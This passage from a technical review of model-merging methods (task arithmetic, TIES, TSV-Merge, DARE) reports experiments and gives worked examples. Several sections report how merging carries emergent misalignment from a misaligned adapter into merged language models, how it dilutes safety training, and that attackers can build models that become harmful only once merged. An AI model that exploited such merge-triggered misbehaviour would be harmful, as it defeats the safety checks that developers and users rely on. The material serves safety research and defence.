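Zhou and Rodolà chose the α and β that brought the merged update closest to the joint oracle's update. On Qwen3-8B, the merged update accounted for 37% of the joint update's squared length, and choosing separate values for each part of the network raised this only to 40%. The parents' updates were almost at right angles, so they were not cancelling each other. Most of the joint update lay in directions that neither parent's update contained.

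Gradually adding the missing part back to the best combination raised success steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%. The missing part alone scored zero on every secret word, so it worked only together with what the parents had learned.

The geometry proves that no choice of α and β can reproduce the joint oracle's weights. It leaves open whether a merge could reproduce the oracle's behaviour, because different weights can sometimes produce the same behaviour. The claim that no merge can do so rests on experiments with several merging methods and mixing weights. A developer who merges two specialists may therefore not get a model that can do tasks requiring both kinds of knowledge, even if the merged model keeps both specialisms.

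A merge can still introduce new harmful behaviour. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can build models that behave safely on their own but give harmful answers once merged.

### Safety training can be diluted too

Whether averaging with a harmless partner makes a model safer depends on whether its safe behaviour comes from the starting model or from the fine-tuning update. Zhou and Rodolà started from models that already had safety training, so shrinking the adapters' harmful changes brought the merged model closer to a safe one. If the safe behaviour comes from the update, averaging weakens it, as happened with GPT-2's correction for toxicity.

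Instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained model into the version developers release, produces such an update. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged the two versions of several open models in varying proportions to reduce overconfidence, which instruction tuning had greatly increased. The table shows their results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with accuracy and calibration error measured on a difficult test of general knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

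| Share of instruction-tuned model | Safety score (toxicity test) | Instruction following | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 0.53 | 39.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 0.43 | 41.4 |
| 80% | 58.1 | 67.1 | 0.40 | 42.1 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 0.27 | 44.1 |
| 0% | 43.2 | 19.4 | 0.02 | 42.4 |

An equal mix of the pretrained and fine-tuned models halved the calibration error and was more accurate than either. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging fine-tuned models did not improve calibration, perhaps because all of them were overconfident. The pretrained model is well calibrated, so merging with it reduces a defect that only the fine-tuned model has.

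But the same merges made the models less safe. Mixing in only 10% of the pretrained model erased about two thirds of the improvement on the toxicity test, while instruction following barely changed. A developer who tested only instruction following would have missed the loss. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, with the safety score falling from 82.8 for the instruction-tuned model to 58.1 for the 90% mix.

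Hu and colleagues argue that any such merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public. Their figures don't quite support this. On the toxicity test, where higher is safer, the pretrained Qwen model scored 60.3 and every merge scored lower, down to 57.8. On a test of hazardous knowledge, where lower is safer, the merges scored the same as the pretrained models or slightly higher. These differences are small and may be noise.

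The toxicity test may also exaggerate how suddenly safety disappears. Gemma's score was 43.2 or 43.3 for every mix from 0% to 50%, which suggests that the test could not register anything lower. The experiment shows that some effects of safety training fade quickly. It doesn't show how quickly refusals fade, because neither test measured whether the models refuse harmful requests.

Merging a fine-tuned model with a safer one can restore its safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that interpolating between a specialist's update and an alignment update made medical and financial models safer with little or no loss of expertise. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) describes a simpler remedy for safety lost during fine-tuning, which is to average the model's weights from before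 and after it. Both methods move the fine-tuned model towards weights that contain the safety training.

### Does one bad model spoil the merge?

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise, which seems to contradict the result with benign adapters. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel et al., 2025) summarizes the 2024 paper as showing that a single misaligned expert can largely determine how safe the merged model is, while the merged model's scores on ordinary tasks hardly change.

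The mixing weight explains some of the difference. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, the merge kept between 45% and 78% of the broad misalignment when the misaligned adapter made up 80% or 90% of the mix, but almost none when it made up 50%. These figures apply to updates of equal length. Many merges don't equalise the lengths, so one update may have much more influence than its nominal share suggests, as the retrieval adapter's did. The merging method also matters. TIES, for instance, removed both kinds of harm faster than a weighted average did.

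The studies also measure different things. Zhou and Rodolà measure how much of the bad model's behaviour remains after merging, while a developer worried about a spoiled merge would want to know how much worse the merged model is than the safe one. A merge can remove most of the bad model's behaviour and still be much worse than the safe model.

Toxicity and refusals also differ from emergent misalignment in what a constituent model has to learn. A constituent may give toxic answers because its training weakened the original model's safeguards or never added any. If several constituents have this weakness and only one has strong safety training, the safety training is the update that the others don't share.

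Roy and colleagues found this pattern when they merged versions of Llama 3 8B, including an ordinary instruction-tuned model, one with extra safety training and two task experts. The table gives the percentage of answers that were toxic and a score for following instructions.

| Model | Toxic answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 18.4% | 78.2 |
| Extra safety training | 6.1% | 74.6 |
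| First expert | 25.8% | 82.4 |
| Second expert | 24.1% | 83.1 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 82.0 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 82.0 |

Only the model with extra safety training had a low rate of toxic answers, and the plain average of the four models lost most of that advantage. The four models' mean rate is 18.6%, so if the merge weighted them equally, it gave toxic answers more often than they did on average. The merged model still followed instructions almost as well as the experts.

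AlignMerge is Roy and colleagues' method for preventing this loss. It starts from the instruction-tuned model and looks for a merged update that balances three aims:

1. Stay close to the experts, with more weight on differences that affect the model's answers most.
2. Avoid changes in the directions that matter most for answers to safety prompts.
3. Keep a separate alignment score above a chosen minimum, such as 95% of the instruction-tuned model's score.

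A case with one weight shows how the first two aims interact. Suppose the experts' average change is m, and the merge chooses a change δ that minimises

g(δ − m)² + aδ²

where g is the cost of departing from the experts and a is the cost of disturbing safety. The best choice is δ = mg/(g + a). If safety doesn't depend on this weight, a is zero and the merge keeps the whole change. If a is four times g, it keeps a fifth. Unlike a plain average, AlignMerge therefore dilutes updates selectively.

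The second aim cannot explain the whole improvement, because it only keeps the merged model close to the instruction-tuned model, which gave toxic answers 18.4% of the time. The method also gives better-aligned models more weight, so part of the improvement may come from using more of the safest model. The toxicity rate was 14.7% without the second aim and 13.9% without the third, so both seem to help. Roy and colleagues report no margins of error. They also chose the alignment score that guides the method, though the toxicity test is a separate measure.

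## Combining different tasks: task arithmetic, TIES and sign conflicts

Roy and colleagues used safety prompts to decide which weight changes a merge should protect. The best-known methods for combining specialist models use only the task vectors, apart from some tuning on held-out data. They differ in how they scale the vectors and in what they do where two vectors conflict.

### Adding, subtracting and scaling task vectors

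For T tasks, task arithmetic builds the merged model as

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T)

The merge coefficient λ multiplies the sum of the task vectors, so with T task vectors, λ = 1/T gives the plain average. Ilharco and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

Subtracting a task vector moves the base model away from what fine-tuning taught. This can make a defect rarer than it was in the base model, which averaging does not aim to do. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which made 57% of its samples toxic, and then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic samples fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, lower than the 1.8% they reached by fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity.

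Subtraction also lowered image models' accuracy on whole tasks. In the largest CLIP model, it cut average accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.8% to 19.0% and accuracy on ImageNet by 2.6 points. It worked less well when fine-tuning had barely improved the model's score on the task. Ilharco and colleagues therefore consider it poorly suited to removing behaviour that the base model already shows strongly.

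They also combined addition and subtraction to classify Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data. They started with a task vector from a model trained on labelled Amazon reviews, added one from a model trained only to predict Yelp text, and subtracted one from a model trained only to predict Amazon text. For T5-Base, a text model from Google, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 92.3% with the first vector alone to 93.0%. A model trained on labelled Yelp reviews reached 93.4%.

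### The eight-task experiment

The main test of addition used eight image tasks: recognising car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and two kinds of satellite image. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on each task and merged every possible subset of the specialists. The best merge of all eight kept 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy, while one model trained on all eight datasets together kept 99.4%. A single set of weights can therefore nearly match the specialists' accuracy, so most of the merged model's shortfall came from merging.

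The gap between the merged model and its specialists widened as the number of tasks grew, but it was narrower for larger models. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, repeated the eight-task merge with three sizes of CLIP. From smallest to largest, the merged models kept 76.5%, 80.0% and 88.8% of the specialists' accuracy.

Task vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, except mainly for related tasks, such as the two kinds of satellite image, or digits and house numbers. Ilharco and colleagues suggested that this is why the vectors can be added with little interference. They also found that a high learning rate reduced the specialists' accuracy more when they were merged than when they were used alone, so a learning rate that suits one specialist may not suit a merge.

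### How large the coefficient should be

A small coefficient dilutes every specialist's update. A large one restores each update but also adds more disturbance from all the others. A simple model shows how these two costs trade off. Take T task vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. On the inputs of one task, the merged model lacks a fraction 1 − λ of the right update and carries a fraction λ of each of the other T − 1. Assume that damage grows with the square of each of these amounts, and that an unrelated update does w times as much damage as an equally large gap in the right one. Then

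damage = (1 − λ)² + w(T − 1)λ²

which is smallest when λ = 1/(1 + w(T − 1)). If w is 1, the best coefficient is 1/T, the plain average. If unrelated updates do no damage, w is 0 and the best choice is to add every update in full.

Ilharco and colleagues found that coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5 were close to the best in many of their merges. For eight tasks, these coefficients correspond to w = 1/3 and w = 1/7 respectively. On this model, losing part of its own update hurts a task three to seven times as much as gaining an equal amount of unrelated updates, so the plain average, with a coefficient of 0.125, dilutes each task's update too much.

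A fixed coefficient is risky, however. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) merged specialists for the same eight image tasks with a coefficient of 0.4, which they took to be the recommended value for merging without tuning. For a small CLIP model, the merge scored 60.4%, compared with 65.8% for the plain average and 70.1% with a tuned coefficient. For a larger CLIP model, the scores were 83.3% with 0.4, 79.6% for the plain average and 84.5% after tuning. With eight tasks, a coefficient of 0.4 keeps 3.2 times as much of each update as the plain average does, which increases both the disturbance to each task from the other seven updates and any defect that only one specialist has by the same factor.

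### When updates leave each other's tasks alone

Unrelated updates would do no damage if each one changed the model only on its own task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this condition weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input x, and let α₁ to α_T be the coefficients of the task vectors. The model is weight disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for every input x of task t

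and if its output equals the base model's, f(x; θ₀), on inputs that belong to none of the tasks. The merged model then treats a traffic sign exactly as a model with only the traffic-sign update would, and treats an unrelated photograph as the base model would.

Real models satisfy this only approximately. For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how often the merged model's predictions on each task differed from those of a model with only that task's update, and added the two rates. In the small CLIP model, the sum was low near the base weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. This supports using smaller coefficients, because the updates interact more as the weights move farther from the base.

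Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP models rely on nonlinear effects. When they replaced each model with a linear approximation around the base weights, accuracy on single tasks fell considerably. Researchers had suspected that adding two updates combines their effects simply because fine-tuning moves the weights very little, so the output changes almost in proportion to the weights.

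The linear versions did interfere with each other less. Fine-tuning the small model in linear form from the start raised the eight-task merge's accuracy from 71.4% to 76.5%. As a share of the specialists' accuracy, this was a rise from 76.5% to 85.4%. Linearising the models only after ordinary fine-tuning also raised that share, to 81.9%, but lowered the merge's accuracy to 57.1%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the higher share to the linear versions' greater disentanglement, and the lower accuracy to their weaker performance on single tasks.

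Weight disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned small networks from random weights, the single-task networks averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, almost the same as before any training. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that the definition of disentanglement describes an ideal result without explaining its cause. It derives a sufficient condition for disentanglement that also makes certain weight vectors orthogonal. On this account, orthogonality is a sign that updates will combine well but may not be the reason they do.

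Disentanglement preserves a specialist's defects as well as its skills. If a specialist misreads stop signs, a perfectly disentangled merge misreads them the same way. A defect such as emergent misalignment breaks the condition, because it changes answers to questions outside the specialist's training subject. The definition also assumes that no two tasks share inputs, so it suits a digit classifier and a satellite-image classifier better than two chatbots that people may ask about anything.

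### TIES step by step

Task arithmetic applies one coefficient to every weight. Yadav and colleagues argued that this ignores two kinds of interference, roughly the dispersion and cancellation that Lee and colleagues later described. They call the second kind, in which two constituents move the same weight in opposite directions, a sign conflict. Their method, TIES, treats each weight separately:

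1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the entries with the largest absolute values, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the entries that remain. The sign of this sum is the elected sign.
3. Average the agreeing values: for each weight, take the mean of the nonzero entries that have the elected sign, and ignore the others.

The result is a single task vector, which TIES multiplies by a merge coefficient and adds to the base. The coefficient multiplies a mean rather than a sum, so a value of 1 in TIES is comparable to 1/T in task arithmetic.

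The following example has three constituents and four weights. The trimming step keeps two entries per vector, and the TIES coefficient is 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Task vector B | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.02 |
| Task vector C | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Plain mean | 0.55 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.22 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | 0.66 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.27 |
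| TIES | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Trimming leaves (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0) for A, (0.7, 0, −0.5, 0) for B and (0, 0, −0.3, 0.6) for C. At the first weight, A's and B's changes have the same sign, so TIES averages 0.9 and 0.7. C's small change no longer lowers the result. Trimming removes all three changes to the second weight. At the third weight, the changes sum to −0.4, so TIES chooses the negative sign and averages −0.5 and −0.3.

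The third weight now suits B and C better than the plain mean did, and A worse. A had moved this weight by 0.4, and the merged model moves it by 0.4 in the other direction. The vote depends on the size of the entries as well as their number. If the three entries were 0.9, −0.4 and −0.4, the positive sign would win although two of the three constituents disagreed, and the merged entry would be 0.9. A constituent with unusually large updates can therefore determine the sign of a large share of the merged entries.

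### A lone update at full strength

Only C made a large change to the fourth weight. The plain mean keeps about a third of that change, while TIES keeps the full 0.6. This helps if the change holds a skill, but if it holds a harmful habit, TIES preserves what averaging would have weakened. The effect grows with the number of merged models, because TIES would still keep all of C's change in a merge of ten if the other nine made no large change to that weight.

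Tests on misaligned models did not show this protection. Zhou and Rodolà merged misaligned LoRA adapters with benign ones under several rules, including DARE, which randomly drops most of each update and scales up the rest. The table shows what percentage of the broad misalignment and of the narrow bad advice remained after merging.

| Model and benign share | Kind of harm | Weighted average | DARE | TIES | DARE, then TIES |
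|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 10% | Broad | 85 | 86 | 48 | 55 |
| | Narrow | 85 | 85 | 66 | 73 |
| Qwen, 30% | Broad | 34 | 30 | 8 | 13 |
| | Narrow | 50 | 55 | 30 | 36 |
| Llama, 10% | Broad | 63 | 71 | 39 | 37 |
| | Narrow | 82 | 87 | 65 | 73 |
| Llama, 30% | Broad | 16 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| | Narrow | 46 | 36 | 16 | 29 |

The two rules that resolve sign conflicts preserved the least of both behaviours. The adapters were trained on the narrow bad advice, so it stands in for any trained skill, and TIES lost more of it than a simple weighted average did. This result is good for a developer who wants to remove the misalignment but bad for one who chose TIES to preserve a specialist's skill.

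Zhou and Rodolà did not establish which step of TIES caused the damage. Discarding small changes is unlikely to explain all of it. When they kept only the largest quarter of the Qwen adapter's entries, without merging it, the adapter retained 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow harm. They conclude that changing an update's direction weakens a behaviour more than removing its small entries does. TIES restores the partner's large changes too, and these may disrupt the adapter more than diluted ones would.

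The comparison also held the mixing weights fixed for every rule. Yadav and colleagues usually tuned TIES's merge coefficient, so the wrong scale may explain part of the loss. The worked example shows how much of a weight change survives, but a behaviour that depends on many weights at once can still fail when some of them change sign.

### The evidence for TIES in 2023

Yadav and colleagues tested TIES on specialist language and image models. One set was (IA)³ adapters, which freeze the base model's weights and learn only multipliers for its activations. The table gives mean scores, with task arithmetic and TIES tuned on held-out data.

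| Models | Specialists | One model trained on all tasks | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (IA)³ adapters, 11 language tasks | 71.4 | 73.1 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| T5-Base, 7 language tasks | 82.8 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-Large, 7 language tasks | 88.8 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| Small CLIP, 8 image tasks | 90.5 | 88.9 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Large CLIP, 8 image tasks | 94.2 | 93.5 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

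TIES beat task arithmetic in every row, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. It still scored 5 to 17 points below the specialists, so it recovered only a modest part of what merging had lost. Without held-out data for tuning, the results were less consistent. On the small CLIP model, a fixed recipe for TIES scored 72.4%, compared with 60.4% for task arithmetic with a scaling factor of 0.4. On T5-Base, TIES scored lower than task arithmetic, at 69.7% compared with 73.2%.

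When Yadav and colleagues merged models for two tasks, task arithmetic and TIES both kept nearly all of the specialists' accuracy, while the plain average lost about 10%. Accuracy fell for every method as they added tasks, and it fell faster for task arithmetic than for TIES. *BYOM* (2023) also reports that both methods lost accuracy rapidly as the number of tasks rose, and that even similar tasks interfered with each other.

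Yadav and colleagues attributed much of this loss to sign conflicts. After trimming the task vectors, they counted the weights where at least two vectors had opposite signs. Conflicts already appeared between two models and became more common as the number of models rose to eleven.

Chance alone would produce a similar trend. If each task vector kept a random fifth of its entries, with random signs, two vectors would conflict at 2% of the weights and eleven would conflict at 46%. Yadav and colleagues also found about as much conflict among ten models fine-tuned for the same task as among models for different tasks. They suspect that large networks have many equally good solutions, so two runs can move a weight in opposite directions and both still solve the task well. A count of conflicts therefore cannot distinguish harmless variation from incompatibility. Sign statistics later failed to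 predict the collapse of a merge between a mathematics model and a coding model.

Yadav and colleagues also tested whether signs matter in a single, unmerged adapter by reversing some entries in its task vector. The more of the largest 20% or 30% of entries they reversed, the more performance fell, and the eventual drop was severe. Reversing the remaining entries had little effect. A specialist model therefore needs the right signs on its large changes. But this experiment reversed changes at full size, while averaging usually shrinks them, so it does not measure how much damage a typical merge does.

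They then replaced the elected signs with those from a model trained on all eleven tasks. This raised the merged adapters' score from 66.4 to 72.0, above the specialists' average and close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. Better signs could evidently help a lot. However, these signs come from the jointly trained model, and a developer who can train that model doesn't need the merge. Estimating the signs from only 32 examples per task gave a score of 67.7.

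### How much of the gain comes from resolving signs?

Yadav and colleagues also removed one part of TIES at a time. The scores below come from held-out validation data, so they differ from those in the previous table.

| Version | T5-Base | (IA)³ adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete TIES | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| No trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| No sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Trimmed zeros included in the mean | 72.6 | 67.5 |
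| Merge coefficient fixed at 1 | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Leaving out the sign election lowered the scores by 1.4 and 1.1 points. Including the zeros in the mean, which dilutes any change that only one model made, lowered them by 1.9 and 3.2. Holding the merge coefficient fixed lowered them by 2.5 and 5.2. The parts of TIES that control the size of the merged update therefore mattered more in these tests than the part that resolves sign conflicts.

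A separate test supports the same conclusion for same-task models. Yadav and colleagues merged ten public BERT fine-tunes for each of three language tasks. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the plain average scored 59.9, task arithmetic 71.8 and TIES 72.2. Task arithmetic differs from the plain average only in its scaling coefficient, so choosing a better coefficient produced nearly all of the improvement. The other two tasks gave similar results, with TIES 0.8 points ahead of task arithmetic on one and 0.4 behind on the other.

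The ablations suggest that excessive dilution was at least as large a problem as sign conflicts, and a larger coefficient alone gives some of TIES's advantage over averaging. This makes it less certain that sign conflicts were a major cause of failed merges, which was reasonable to believe in 2023 because TIES was designed to resolve them and beat earlier methods in most tests.

### Directions instead of single weights

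Later papers question whether to look for interference one weight at a time. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) points out that *TIES-Merging* and similar work treated each parameter independently. But a neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so the effect of one weight depends on the others and on which inputs tend to occur together.

Two tasks can change a weight in opposite directions and still keep their full effect when their changes are added. Suppose a neuron has two input weights. Task A changes them by (1, 2) and task B by (2, −1), so their signs conflict at the second weight. If A's inputs are always (1, 2), A's change raises the neuron's output by 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. If B's inputs are always (2, −1), B's change also raises it by 5. The sum of the two changes is (3, 1), which raises the output by 3 + 2 = 5 on A's inputs and 6 − 1 = 5 on B's.

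TIES without trimming would resolve the sign conflict in A's favour and produce (1.5, 2). This adds 5.5 on A's inputs but only 1 on B's, so it removes most of the effect of B's update even though the conflict did no harm. Tasks can also interfere without a sign conflict. If B's change were (2, 1) instead, both tasks would agree on every sign, but their sum, (3, 3), would add 9 on A's inputs, where A needs 5.

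Fine-tuning's update to a whole layer is a matrix, which the singular value decomposition splits into components. Each component responds to one pattern in the layer's inputs and adds one pattern to its outputs, scaled by a number that gives the component's strength. In *Task Singular Vectors*, Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) found that a few components contain most of what the model learns in fine-tuning. When they kept only the strongest 3% of components in each layer of the small CLIP model, mean accuracy over 20 tasks fell by about 1.5%.

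They then measured how much the components of different tasks overlap. Put all the tasks' output patterns side by side as the columns of a matrix U, their input patterns as the columns of V, and their strengths along the diagonal of Σ. Their measure for a layer is

interference = ‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

where I is the identity matrix and the double bars stand for a measure of the total size of the entries. UᵀU lists the overlap between every pair of output patterns. It equals I when all the patterns are at right angles, and the interference is then zero. The supplement to *Task Singular Vectors* adds that partial overlap can be constructive or destructive, so the measure detects interaction without showing whether it helps.

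Their merging method, TSV-Merge, reduces this overlap in four steps:

1. Split each task's update to a layer into components, and keep the strongest 1/T of them, where T is the number of tasks.
2. Collect the remaining output patterns of all the tasks in one matrix and the input patterns in another.
3. Replace the patterns in each matrix with the closest set that are all at right angles.
4. Rebuild the components from the new patterns and the old strengths, add them up, multiply the sum by a merge coefficient and add the result to the base.

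The table gives the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialists'.

| Method | Small CLIP, 8 tasks | Small CLIP, 20 tasks | Large CLIP, 8 tasks | Large CLIP, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.6 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Plain average | 72.1 | 67.5 | 83.2 | 75.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 76.6 | 66.8 | 88.7 | 78.1 |
| TSV-Merge | 92.3 | 84.3 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

With 20 tasks, task arithmetic did slightly worse than the plain average on the small model, and neither was far above the base. TSV-Merge kept 84.3%. Its gains are much larger than those TIES made over task arithmetic, although this comparison did not include TIES. Crisostomi reports that discarding weak components and reducing the overlap helped more together than their separate effects would suggest. In the small CLIP model, interference fell and accuracy rose for 8, 14 and 20 tasks.

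This work also weakens the idea that nearly orthogonal task vectors are safe to add. The angle between two task vectors summarizes millions of weights in one number, so the vectors can be nearly orthogonal overall and still overlap in the few components that matter most. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Marczak and colleagues that this happens and that the angle correlates only weakly with the gain from merging.

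The strongest components are not always the best ones to merge. *AdaRank* (2025) added one task's components to a merge of the other tasks and found that a strong component could harm those tasks more than it helped its own. The number of components needed also varied between tasks and layers, so keeping the same share for every task and layer may discard too much from some updates and too little from others.

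TSV-Merge has much the same weakness as TIES in handling defects. If a component is at right angles to everything in the other updates, the third step leaves it unchanged and a coefficient of 1 restores it in full, whether it holds a skill or a harmful habit. If two specialists have nearly the same component at equal strength, a plain sum would count it almost twice, while TSV-Merge counts it about once. But TSV-Merge also enlarges the small difference between the two versions to the same strength as the part they share, which could amplify a quirk that was barely present in either specialist. Gargiulo and colleagues measured accuracy on image tasks, which would reveal such a change only if it affected the predicted labels. Zhou and Rodolà did not include TSV-Merge in their tests on misaligned adapters.

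## Dropping most of each update at random: DARE

TIES keeps the largest entries of each task vector. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that for many language models a random tenth of the entries works almost as well as the complete vector, provided that the remaining entries become larger to make up for the missing ones. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), treats each task vector separately before merging:

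1. Choose a drop rate p, such as 0.9.
2. Set each entry of the task vector to zero with probability p, whatever its size.
3. Divide the remaining entries by 1 − p. At a drop rate of 0.9, this makes them ten times as large.
4. Merge the resulting vectors by any method, such as task arithmetic or TIES.

An entry τ becomes τ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and zero otherwise. Its expected value is therefore still τ. Its expected square is τ²/(1 − p), and subtracting τ² gives

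variance = τ² × p/(1 − p)

The variance is 9τ² at a drop rate of 0.9 and 99τ² at 0.99. At the 0.9 rate, an entry of 0.001 becomes 0.01 one time in ten and zero the other nine, so its standard deviation is 0.003.

A network can tolerate so much noise because each neuron adds up thousands of weighted inputs. Suppose an update changes a neuron's output through 3,600 inputs, each contributing the same amount c. The total change is 3,600c. At a drop rate of 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 3c × √3,600 = 180c, or 5% of the total. If half the contributions were positive and half negative, the noise would be just as large, but the total change would be close to zero.

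### How much a single model can lose

Yu and colleagues first applied DARE to unmerged models fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics, code and text classification. Dropping 90% of the entries in each update usually made little difference. With 99% dropped, the 70-billion-parameter version of WizardMath, a mathematics model, still performed well, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters failed.

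Rescaling was essential. With 90% of the entries dropped and the rest rescaled, the activations in each layer had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original ones. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68 for the smallest WizardMath. But rescaling helps only when the entries are dropped at random. When Yu and colleagues instead dropped the smallest 70% of the entries in 7-billion-parameter models, the score on school mathematics problems was 46.7 without rescaling and 0.4 with it. The largest entries already contain most of the update, so enlarging them makes the update too large.

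DARE also requires small updates. Most of the fine-tunes that Yu and colleagues studied had changed each weight by less than 0.002. They tested larger changes using WizardCoder, a fine-tune of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with further training on 500 billion tokens of mostly code. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 2 as the base and dropped only 10% of the update's entries, WizardCoder's scores on two coding tests fell from 63.4 and 55.4 to zero.

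The variance formula shows why such a low drop rate can do so much damage. An update entry of 0.01 at a drop rate of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.0033, compared with 0.0006 for an entry of 0.0002 at a drop rate of 0.9. The noise is proportional to the update, but how much noise the network can tolerate depends on the base weights, which are the same size in both cases.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, found the same weakness in a mathematics model whose weights had moved by 0.017 on average. Its score on school mathematics fell from 64.5 to 51.0 at a drop rate of 0.1 and to zero at 0.3. They also point out that an unchanged expected value is limited reassurance, because a developer applies DARE only once and has to use the result. With 99% of the entries dropped, BERT's score on one paraphrase test had a standard deviation of six points over four random draws.

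### What merging gained

Yu and colleagues then merged three fine-tunes of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, one each for instructions, mathematics and code. The first row of the table gives the best score any of the three achieved on each test.

| Model | Following instructions | School mathematics | Coding (HumanEval) | Coding (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constituent | 67.2 | 64.2 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
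| Task arithmetic | 69.0 | 58.5 | 18.3 | 29.8 |
| DARE, then task arithmetic | 69.3 | 56.5 | 23.2 | 31.6 |
| TIES | 65.9 | 62.6 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| DARE, then TIES | 72.5 | 58.0 | 29.3 | 31.4 |

DARE improved instruction following and coding but lowered the mathematics score under both merging methods. Every merge scored lower on coding than the instruction model, which scored higher than the code model.

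Yu and colleagues emphasise larger gains, but they measure them against one of the models that went into the merge, so the gains include the effect of merging itself. Merging the mathematics model with the instruction model improved on the mathematics model by 3.18% on school mathematics, but the merge scored 66.26 with DARE and 66.34 without it. Another merge improved on the code model by 19.57% on MBPP. It scored 33.0 with DARE and 32.4 without it, and the instruction model alone scored 34.0.

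DARE made more difference to TIES. When Yu and colleagues merged the instruction and code models with TIES alone, the result scored zero on both coding tests. Applying DARE first raised the scores to 18.3 and 26.4. They suggest that TIES's trimming had removed small entries that mattered, whereas after DARE the trimming removes mostly zeros. Task arithmetic without DARE still did better, scoring 31.7 and 32.4 on the same tests. For BERT and a similar model, the average effect of adding DARE to five merging methods ranged from a loss of 0.03% to a gain of 0.84%.

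### Fewer collisions at single weights

Yu and colleagues expected DARE to reduce interference because sparse task vectors rarely change the same weight. At a drop rate of 0.9, two task vectors overlap at 1% of the weights, and only one of them changes a further 18%. Overlap becomes more common as the number of models grows. In a merge of eight, when one task vector keeps its entry for a weight, there is a 48% chance that the other seven have all dropped theirs.

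Avoiding collisions does not remove the conflict, though. Suppose two task vectors change a weight by 0.2 and −0.2, so their sum is zero. After DARE at a drop rate of 0.9, the sum is 2 with 9% probability, −2 with 9% probability, and zero otherwise. The changes still cancel on average, but any single merge may contain a change ten times as large as either model made. Two updates can also interfere through different weights of the same neuron.

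In task arithmetic, the expected merged update is the same with and without DARE. The small differences in the table's task arithmetic rows may therefore be partly due to chance or to the choice of merge coefficient.

TIES is different because it ignores zeros when it averages. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes a version of TIES that replaces trimming with random dropping. If only one model keeps its entry for a given weight, the merge uses ten times the original entry, without dividing by the number of models. For two entries with the same sign, the expected result is 95% of their sum, whereas their mean is 50% of their sum. A merge coefficient that suits ordinary TIES may therefore be too large after DARE.

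### What random dropping does to a defect

DARE treats defects and skills the same way. In a plain average, an update found in only one model is expected to shrink as much as it would without DARE. If TIES is applied after DARE and the other models didn't change the same weights, the update keeps its full expected size.

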